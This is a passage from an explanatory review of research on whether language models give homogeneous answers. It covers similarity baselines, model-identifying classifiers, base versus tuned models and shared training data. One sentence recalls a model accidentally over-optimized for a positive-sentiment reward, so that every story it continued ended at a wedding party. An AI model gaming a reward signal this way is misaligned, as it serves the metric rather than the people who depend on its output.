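Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Parikh ordered each major company's models by release date and found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had moved towards the common answers, while several of the newest Claude models had moved away. No overall trend remained once Parikh compared small models and flagships separately. Embeddings may also show only part of the trend. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models had grown further apart on 14 of the 21 textual measures that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026.

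## The case that models remain distinct and the sameness is overstated

Critics of the Artificial Hivemind accept most of the measurements behind it but dispute how to interpret them. They argue that the usual similarity scores lack a fair comparison, that software can almost always identify which model wrote a text, and that models differ in many ways that a single score doesn't capture.

### What counts as a high score

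A similarity score of 0.8 is high or low only relative to a baseline. Suppose two people explain how they make tomato soup. One roasts the tomatoes with garlic, and the other simmers them with cream. Both explanations still mention tomatoes, salt and a pot, and both are instructions, so their embeddings will probably be close together. To find out whether one cook copied the other, a researcher would need to know how similar two independent cooks' explanations usually are. Statisticians call this baseline a null distribution, meaning the spread of scores to expect if the suspected effect were absent.

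Schaeffer and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' comparison using pairs of answers to different prompts, drawn from 43 models' answers that Jiang's group had shared. Only about one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8. The comparison matches, for example, a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any writers who stay on topic, human or machine, will give answers to the same prompt that are more alike than these pairs.

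Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, a language model named the main idea of each of 100 answers per prompt. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by embedding, and the researchers treated different groups as different ideas.

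| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (named by a language model) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.723 | 32% |

Two answers can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. The score does carry some information, since a pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a fixed threshold means different things for different prompts. With the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another.

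The stricter comparison shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of their same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 3.1 times the rate for different ideas in the table's second row and 1.9 times the rate in the third.

This excess allows a rough estimate of how many pairs share an idea. If 20% of different-idea pairs and all same-idea pairs score above 0.8, about half of all pairs must share an idea for the overall rate to reach 61.2%. If the rate for different-idea pairs is 32% instead, the share is about 43%. Some same-idea pairs surely score below 0.8, which would raise both estimates. But the calculation mixes data from different models, prompts and sampling settings, so it can only suggest that a good deal of repetition remains.

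The stricter comparison may also be too strict. All its answers come from models, so if models share a way of writing metaphors, that style raises the score even for different ideas and becomes part of the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that a shared style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. Without human answers, they couldn't determine whether style adds more when the topic is the same.

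### How varied the metaphors are

Jiang and colleagues described the answers about time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers, based on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Such a map discards most of the detail. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

The metaphor labels, by contrast, showed one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no sizable second cluster. In the 750 newer answers, the river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors.) In the 2,150 answers from Jiang's group, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

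The models look hardly more original after this correction. Much of the variety in the newer answers came from a few models that offered a list of metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, where two equally common metaphors would have given 2.

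The choice of topic is a more serious problem for the original example. Schaeffer and colleagues twice sampled 100 answers on each of twelve topics and had a language model name the main idea of each answer. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% for food and 23% for nature. A study that had opened with metaphors about nature would have given readers a much weaker impression of sameness.

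Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues drew that conclusion because a sampling method called min-p left most of the repetition in place. But an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors found no sign that the method increases variety. Its failure is therefore little evidence against other ways of getting more varied answers from an existing model, such as rewording the prompt.

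### Comparing models with people

The lack of human answers for comparison is a larger gap. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might often choose it too. They would certainly agree on how to finish "as busy as a". Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

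The complaint about a missing human baseline applies to Jiang and colleagues' study, but other tasks have one. Wenger and Kenett found that people's answers to creativity tests varied much more than models' answers. Two people listing unusual uses for a book are also answering the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why two models' lists are more alike.

To guard against answers from chatbots, Wenger and Kenett excluded 12 of their 114 recruits for finishing suspiciously fast or failing attention checks. The later comparisons by Parikh and by Davey and colleagues also found more agreement among models than among people. Nobody has measured how often people would choose the river. The human evidence therefore supports the general claim that models are unusually alike, but it can't show how much of the similarity in Jiang and colleagues' data is unusual.

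The repetition also appears in newer models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity among answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original study.

### Software that can tell models apart

One of Jiang and colleagues' tests gave an early sign that models remain somewhat distinct. Of the 1,250 answers they pooled from 25 models, the 50 most similar came from about eight models. If the models' answers were completely separate, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out what would happen in the opposite case, where nothing about an answer indicates which model wrote it.

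In that case, the 50 answers would resemble a random draw from the pool. Each model wrote 50 of the 1,250 answers, so a random draw of 50 has about a 0.125 chance of including none from a given model. On average, the draw would include answers from 25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 21.9, models. The observed eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. This is only a rough guide, because the 50 most similar answers aren't a random draw.

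In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues tested more directly whether models can be told apart by their writing. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to prompts from a large set of chatbot conversations. They then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer, using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

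To find out which features identified each model, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarize the answers.

| Version of the answers | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
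| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words lowered accuracy only slightly, so a large part of the signal lies in which words a model uses and how often. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing and translation replace most of the words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning. That is plausible, but a paraphrase usually keeps an answer's length, level of detail and order of points, and any of these could help identify the model. A summary removes much of this information, which may be why accuracy fell so far on summaries, though it was still nearly three times the rate of guessing.

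Recent models are also easy to tell apart. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers on the product reviews from their imitation experiment. Using little more than word counts, the classifiers correctly identified the source of a review, either one of the six models or a person, about 87% of the time. They often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro, and often misclassified reviews by Gemini 3 Pro as human.

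### Why similar texts can be easy to identify

A classifier can exploit differences too small for a reader to notice, so these results need not conflict with the evidence that models give much the same answers. Suppose a word appears in 55% of one model's answers and 45% of another's. Guessing the first model when the word appears would be right only 55% of the time. With 100 independent clues like this, half of them more common in each model's answers, choosing the model that most of the clues point to would be right about 84% of the time. With 400 clues, it would be right about 98% of the time.

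Real clues overlap, so they add less than this, but the principle holds. Gupta and Ishihara found that the same common words helped identify most of the sources, and that the sources differed mainly in how much weight each word carried. Their list of the most useful features includes several contractions twice, such as "don't" and "I've", most likely because some models type a straight apostrophe and others a curly one, a difference few readers would notice.

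A classifier also learns to ignore whatever the models have in common. If all five models compared time to a river in every answer, the word "river" wouldn't help tell them apart, and the classifier would rely on other words. Its accuracy could stay at 97% even if every answer contained the same idea.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any answers from Grok and then gave it Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Because the classifier had to choose one of the models it knew, this shows that most of Grok's answers looked more like ChatGPT's than like those of the other models it could choose, not that the two were nearly identical. A classifier trained on both could tell them apart 97.7% of the time.

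A model may not need much individuality to be identifiable. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing text to its source, cites evidence that even models trained on identical data can acquire recognizable fingerprints, because training involves chance. The survey also warns that identification depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites recent findings that a classifier trained on text in one language doesn't always work reliably in another.

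The classifier results therefore refute the strongest version of the sameness claim, that the models are interchangeable. They don't measure how many different ideas a user would get by consulting all five.

### Alike in meaning, different in manner

Qiu and colleagues replaced the single similarity score with 25 measures, some of meaning and others of vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Before applying the measures to models, they checked what makes two answers seem alike to people.

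Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three annotators for each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form. Meaning influenced the overall ratings more than form did, but both mattered. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, yet the annotators gave them 2 out of 5 overall, with 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

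Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the annotators' ratings for meaning, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure that used the same embedding model but matched the two answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. For form, the correlation with embedding similarity was 0.140, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 90 pairs. The annotators' ratings of form tracked visible features such as lists and length, which embeddings largely fail to capture. These results weaken any argument that rests on embeddings alone, though the sample is small for ranking the alternatives.

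Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 everyday prompts, after removing instructions about style and format from the prompts. To put all 25 measures on one scale, they calculated a normalized similarity, N:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt. D_inter is the average distance between two different models' answers to the same prompt. D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and prompts. If switching models makes no difference, D_inter equals D_intra and N is 1. If two models' answers to the same prompt are as far apart as random answers, D_inter equals D_random and N is 0.

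For embedding similarity, the three distances were 0.895 (random), 0.176 (between models) and 0.101 (within a model). N is therefore 0.719 / 0.794, or 0.905, the highest value of any measure.

| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
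| Length | 0.433 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues summarize the pattern as models saying similar things in different words. This summary fits the classifier results well, since openings were among the features that helped identify Sun and colleagues' models. It also fits the shared register, because the models use a fairly similar mix of parts of speech.

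However, the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is partly an effect of the formula. The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, the same undemanding comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Because a prompt largely determines what an answer is about, random answers differ greatly in meaning and N comes out high. A prompt has much less influence on whether a model opens with a stock phrase, so random answers differ in their openings about as much as two models' answers to one prompt do. N then falls towards 0 even if that difference is small. Qiu and colleagues recognize this problem with measures that depend little on the prompt, and advise reading N only as a ranking, alongside the raw distances.

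The raw distances support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Answers from two different models were about 1.7 times as far apart in overall meaning as two answers from the same model. The ratio was 4.8 for openings and 5.1 for headings. Models differ more in openings and headings than in meaning, but switching models still adds some variation in meaning.

Someone tired of one chatbot's style can find another with different openings, layout and vocabulary. Switching helps less with finding new ideas, because the measures on which models differ most have little to do with ideas. The 18 models were also mostly small ones that anyone can download, and Qiu and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

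### Whether newer models are converging

Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies have grown more alike since 2023, while Qiu and colleagues found that models have grown further apart on most of the measures that changed. The two studies agree on the only measure they share, the embedding distance between models. Qiu and colleagues found that it fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, and Patel and colleagues also reported a fall. The disagreement comes from measures that only Qiu and colleagues used.

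| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | −10.0% |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

The two measures of meaning moved in opposite directions, which is possible because an embedding of a whole answer mostly reflects its topic and general theme. If one model's advice on sleeping better is to keep regular hours and another's is to cool the bedroom, the embeddings of the two answers may be close because both are about sleep habits, but their individual sentences have little in common. Newer models may therefore be settling on the same themes while making different points about them.

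Part of the 9.6% increase could also come from answer length. Models now differ more in how long their answers are, and a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one. Length may have affected Patel and colleagues' results on Alternate Uses too.

The studies also sampled different models. Patel and colleagues' 68 models included commercial ones, while Qiu and colleagues' trend uses 15 downloadable models from five families. Each family has one release per year, which leaves only ten pairs of families to compare each year. The models' sizes and designs also changed between releases. Neither study can establish what caused its trend, and Qiu and colleagues did not use a test like the Alternate Uses Task, where Patel and colleagues found the largest decline. The evidence that models are converging in broad themes is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they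 are diverging in wording and manner comes from a narrower set of models.

Qiu and colleagues' data show a clearer trend in how much each model repeats itself. The distance between one model's answers to the same prompt changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. For example, each model's answers became more uniform in how common their words are, while the models moved further apart on that measure. Someone who asks one of these newer models the same question twice is likely to get more similar answers than in 2024, even if a rival model's answer now differs more.

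## How older base models wrote

Before chatbots, people mostly used base models. They typed the beginning of a text, and the model continued it in whatever style the beginning suggested. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the prompt. Comparing today's chatbots with such models can help show whether the chatbots' shared style came from tuning or existed before it.

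### Imitation, drift and loops

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, so it imitated web pages, including their clutter. Holtzman and colleagues gave a version of it the first sentence of a news story about young whales stranded in Western Australia. One continuation had a photo credit in the middle of a paragraph. Another drifted into a list of killer whale catastrophes, beginning with "Up to 12 orcas struck by lightning" in 1986.

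The model's text could quickly become incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues also gave it the opening of a story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they drew each token from the model's full set of probabilities, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor told Sky News that the animals say "Lunch, marge." Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one odd token makes others more likely.

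Avoiding unlikely tokens caused the opposite problem. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall, turned the unicorn story into the name of a Mexican university, repeated over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made the next one more probable.

Loops could also start by chance. *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2021) examined 5,000 texts from the smallest GPT-2, sampled with a top-p of 0.95. In one loop, the model repeated a phrase containing "She walks in beauty". On the first pass, "She" and "walks" were each one option among many. By the third, both were highly likely, and "in" and "beauty" were almost certain.

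Users dealt with uneven output by trying again. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced a reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and did worse on technical ones. It also reported sudden changes of topic and impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI and many users chose the samples they published by hand, so the best-known examples probably make base models look like better writers than they usually were.

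*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes early models as having incoherent personalities, which was a problem in conversation but helped people who wanted literature from many perspectives.

### What users noticed in text-davinci-002

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and called its largest base version davinci. It later offered text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. A researcher writing as Janus compared the two through informal experiments in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which gave many people their first description of mode collapse.

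The base model gave widely varied answers to the prompt "Are bugs real?" The tuned model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. Janus then rewrote parts of this reply and had the model continue from there. One edit added a claim that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The continuation fit the new sentence but reached exactly the same conclusion as before, that the individual must decide.

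Asking for random numbers gave a similar result. For an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 assigned far more probability to 97 than to any other number. On other prompts, its most likely answer was often 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10–70%.

Janus at first wrongly blamed RLHF, including in the post's original title. According to a reader's comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Another commenter reported that OpenAI's Jan Leike had told them the model-written answers came from a mix of earlier models, with very few, if any, from base models. Text-davinci-002 may have learned its habits by imitating earlier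 models that already had them.

A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. It also corrected the base model used for comparison from davinci to code-davinci-002, which both tuned models were built on. Across four random-number prompts, code-davinci-002's choices were not consistently more varied than the tuned models'.

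Another of Janus's examples looked weaker after the follow-up. In a story about a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA, text-davinci-002 kept making the lawyer leave early. The follow-up ran the story ten times on davinci, and someone left in six of the runs. Three more ended in loops, including one in which two characters keep accusing each other over "the status quo". However, the temperature was only 0.3, which makes both repetition and similar endings across runs more likely.

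These results indicate that RLHF did not cause one particular habit, but they don't rule out that it reduces variety in general. A commenter on the follow-up objected that text-davinci-003 wrote a much narrower range of poetry than text-davinci-002. The same commenter pointed out that a model can have many options for each token and still reach the same outcome every time. Janus's post includes an extreme case that Paul Christiano recalled from his time at OpenAI. Researchers had accidentally over-optimized a model for a positive-sentiment reward, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party.

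### How well models continue a human text

Janus's examples were striking but chosen by one user. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared base and tuned models systematically. Their English test used 500 texts from a multi-genre collection of contemporary British writing. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the rest of the original.

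Base models received only the text. Tuned models also needed an instruction to continue it in the same manner and style, because otherwise they tended to summarize the passage or answer questions in it.

The researchers measured style with a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. A program counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, and groups of features that tend to occur together form six dimensions. One dimension runs from storytelling to non-narrative text. Another runs from text that is hard to understand without knowing the situation, such as "She left it there last night," to explicit text, such as "The surveyor left the report in the office on Monday."

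Human style also changes in the course of a text, so the researchers scaled each difference by the variation between the two parts of the human originals:

b_d = (average difference between the human and model continuations on dimension d) / SE_d

B = √(b_1² + b_2² + … + b_6²)

SE_d is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts on dimension d. B combines the six dimensions into one score, and a lower B means the model's average style is closer to the human one.

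Most models made the texts more informational and less personal, and spelled out references that a human writer would have left readers to infer from the situation. This last shift was especially strong and consistent. The base model davinci-002 largely avoided it and did very well overall, although it differed significantly from the human texts on three other dimensions.

OpenAI released davinci-002 in August 2023, and its *davinci-002* page describes the model as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, without training to follow instructions. Because the model's training data ends in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Milička and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value for being free of fallout.

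The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored best. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. If old, uncontaminated training text were the whole explanation, davinci-002 should have come first. Several of the tuned models that did worse, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also older than Llama 3.1, so age alone can't explain why tuned models drift from the style they are given.

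One test passage came from a memoir whose author describes saying "Hope so!" whenever she wasn't confident. Base Llama continued in the same plain, reflective voice, with a sentence about hearing a doctor talk about patients. GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving". The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and those texts received very similar scores on two of the dimensions.

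B is based on averages, so a model that makes some texts too formal and others too casual can still score well. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), which describes the same collection of generated texts, reports that models tended to drift away from the topic or style at a temperature of 1, and that davinci-002 tended to repeat sentences at 0. The good results for base models apply to English. In Czech, davinci-002 often produced something like nonsense poetry, and Llama 3.1 wrote nothing usable.

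### Random numbers, games and poems

Base models are trained to continue a text in its own style, so the benchmark favors them. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave base and tuned models the same requests instead. They tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, each in its base version and four tuned versions. One tuned version was Meta's own, Llama Instruct, and the other three used different parts of the Tülu 3 recipe. All versions of a given size share a base model, so differences between them must come from tuning or from how the researchers worded each version's prompts.

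West and Potts asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick, and Llama Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models preferred 7 only slightly. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers. This suggests that tuning amplified an existing preference.

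The researchers then asked the models for ten random integers at once, from eleven possible numbers. A random sequence like this contains about three repeats on average, and fewer than one in 600 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, but every tuned model most often produced none. Some of the larger tuned models used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than their base model did, so their answers looked more random even though they tended to avoid repeats.

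Predictability is a greater disadvantage in a game. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can gain a long-run advantage over a player who favours one move, but not over one who chooses at random. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. They also set up a version of hide-and-seek in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter models.

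| Model | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses | Hide-and-seek: wins |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 points | 85.7% |
| Base | −15.0 points | 75.5% |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 points | 53.1% |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 points | 33.2% |
| Tülu with DPO | −34.0 points | 34.9% |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 points | 31.0% |

The base model also lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won, so it was far from perfectly random. But every tuned version was easier to beat, and Llama Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. Tuned models tended to become more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The version with only instruction tuning stayed closest to the base model, which suggests that the later stages of tuning made the models even more predictable. Among the smaller models, the hide-and-seek results followed this pattern less closely,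 and Llama Instruct did slightly better than the version with only instruction tuning.

In the last test, West and Potts had the larger base model and two tuned ones write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems from each model and had people compare them in pairs. In separate sets of comparisons, people chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one and the one they preferred.

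The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends with "wake up brain!" The coffee poem that won for pleasantness, written by another model, begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and later calls coffee "a soothing friend". Three of that model's five coffee poems open with the same line about aroma, and the other two open with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". One tuned model's five poems about sleep all begin with "Softly".

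People didn't generally prefer the more original poems. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08), but a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, although one came first in its contest. The experiment covered only four topics, so it is weak evidence about poetry in general. A contest also favours a model whose work is uneven, because it rewards the model for its single best poem.

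### Older base models against newer tuned ones

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news writing by base models released before October 2023, including the first LLaMA models, with that of newer tuned models such as GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3. Each model received the headline of a *New York Times* article and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and wrote the rest. The results appear to show a decline in diversity from one generation of models to the next, but the two groups differ in tuning as well as age.

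The researchers analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English, then calculated the entropy of the grammatical constructions and of the word types, which are categories based on how a word behaves in a sentence. The newer models were less varied on both measures. Human journalists used the most varied constructions, but the older base models had the most varied word types. The journalists' writing hardly changed between the two periods.

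Sentence length shows how far the newer models had moved.

| Source | Average sentence, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Older base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Newer tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The journalists and the older models mixed long and short sentences, but the newer models almost never wrote short ones. The newer models also used fewer names, dates and measurements. In a typical sentence, an older model wrote that a named senator had told a named publication he would oppose $650 million in military aid, while a newer one wrote that a tariff strategy "could harm economic growth and job creation". The older models' details were not necessarily true, and Gude and colleagues suggest that tuning may have taught the newer models to avoid details they could get wrong.

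The study can't separate the effect of tuning from that of age, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were tuned. The prompts also differed, in that the base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. That request alone could discourage short sentences and fragments.

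The closest pair in the study is the original Mistral 7B and its tuned successor. They are the same size, and the share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4% between them. But even for this pair, the version, the tuning and the prompt all changed at once. To isolate tuning, the researchers would have needed older tuned models and newer base models as well. West and Potts compared models with the same base. So did Reinhart and colleagues, who found that tuning moved Llama away from human rates of many grammatical features. Their results make tuning a likely cause of much of the decline that Gude and colleagues measured, but they can't show how much.

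### Whether newer base models already sound like assistants

More and more chatbot text has appeared on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers train new base models on web text. A recent base model could therefore have picked up the assistant style before being tuned. Milička and colleagues raise this possibility for Llama and Mistral, whose training text may include other models' output.

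Milička and colleagues' own results show little sign of it in Llama 3.1, whose training data runs to December 2023. That model's output came closest to the human texts, ahead of a base model whose data ends before ChatGPT. The stock phrase "a testament to the" provides similar evidence. It appeared 163 times per million words across all the generated English texts and never in the human collection. It was common in tuned models from several companies, but rare or absent in base models.

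One faint sign points in the other direction. The records for the English texts list 1.6% of base Llama's continuations as refusals, compared with none of davinci-002's. Refusing a request is typical of an assistant, but 1.6% is only about eight texts.

This evidence comes mainly from one base model, and newer base models were probably trained on much more chatbot text. The test also makes the assistant style unlikely to appear, because 500 words of a memoir or a news report strongly constrain how the model continues. A short question constrains it much less, so any assistant style the model has learned would be more likely to appear.

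## First explanation: the models learned from the same text

The simplest explanation for the resemblance between models is that developers trained them on much the same text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as closely related because all of them learned from the web, directly or through other models' output. On this view, people compare time to a river more often than to a pickpocket, so every model learns that preference in pretraining, and later tuning only exposes it.

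The difficulty is that the web also contains pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce those too.

### Why prediction alone preserves variety

For each token in its pretraining text, a model receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, the penalty is:

L = −Σ_i q_i ln p_i

Here q_i is the share of the time that token i comes next in the training text, and p_i is the model's probability for it. L equals the entropy of the q_i plus a mismatch term, which is never negative and is zero only when every p_i equals q_i. The model with the lowest possible L therefore matches the frequencies of its training text.

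Suppose the word after "Time is a" in the training text is "river" 40% of the time, "thief" 30%, "teacher" 20% and "candle" 10%. A model that copies these shares has an average penalty of 1.28. A model that gives "river" 97% and the other words 1% each has an average penalty of 2.78, because its penalty is large whenever another word comes next. Pretraining therefore pushes a model away from always choosing the most common word. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the first model would choose "candle" 10% of the time.

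Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found this kind of copying in real models. They used two base models whose developers had published the exact mix of training text, including books, computer code, Wikipedia and web pages. They had each model write 2,048 texts, each starting from a single random token. A classifier then sorted the texts by the type of source they resembled. The proportions roughly matched the training mix, apart from some confusion between two overlapping collections of web pages. The experiment shows copying only for broad types of text, which is easier than copying the frequency of each metaphor.

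Base models also keep more variety than their tuned versions when they continue Reddit discussions, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). The difference appeared on all three of the paper's measures, which cover wording and meaning.

Shared text can therefore explain why two models know the same range of metaphors, but not why each uses so little of that range. For that, the explanation needs a second step, in which the prompt selects one narrow part of what the model has learned. The web mixes many kinds of writing, and a model has to infer from the prompt which kind it is continuing:

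P(river | prompt) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) × P(river | k)

The sum runs over kinds of text k. P(k | prompt) is the probability that the prompt belongs to that kind, and P(river | k) is how often that kind of text uses the river as its metaphor for time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the river appears in 85% of time metaphors in study guides, 30% in blogs and 10% in poems. If a prompt has a 10% chance of belonging to a study guide, 60% to a blog and 30% to a poem, the model will use the river about 30% of the time. If those chances are 95%, 4% and 1%, the river's share rises to 82%. In both cases the model accurately reproduces how often each kind of text uses the river. If tuning makes every request look like a line from a study guide, the model will nearly always use the metaphor most common in study guides.

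### How much text developers share

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) compared what developers had published about their training data. Models in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi families all used parts of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. The GPT, Llama and PaLM families also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Vu and colleagues conclude that training sets taken from the web overlap substantially. However, their best evidence is about older models, because developers' papers stopped giving such details after 2023.

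Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) say in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* that this common pool of text probably contributes to the similarity between models, along with similar training objectives and tuning methods.

A European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, while Google (2026) lists "publicly available web documents" for its Gemini 3 family. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) reviewed the summaries available in August and reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers mention Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled itself. AIAL has since found 80 summaries, but its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, still lists 46 models without one.

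These summaries don't show how large the overlap is. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers use the official form to report whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it. Disclosures under a Californian law add little, since the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset in theirs.

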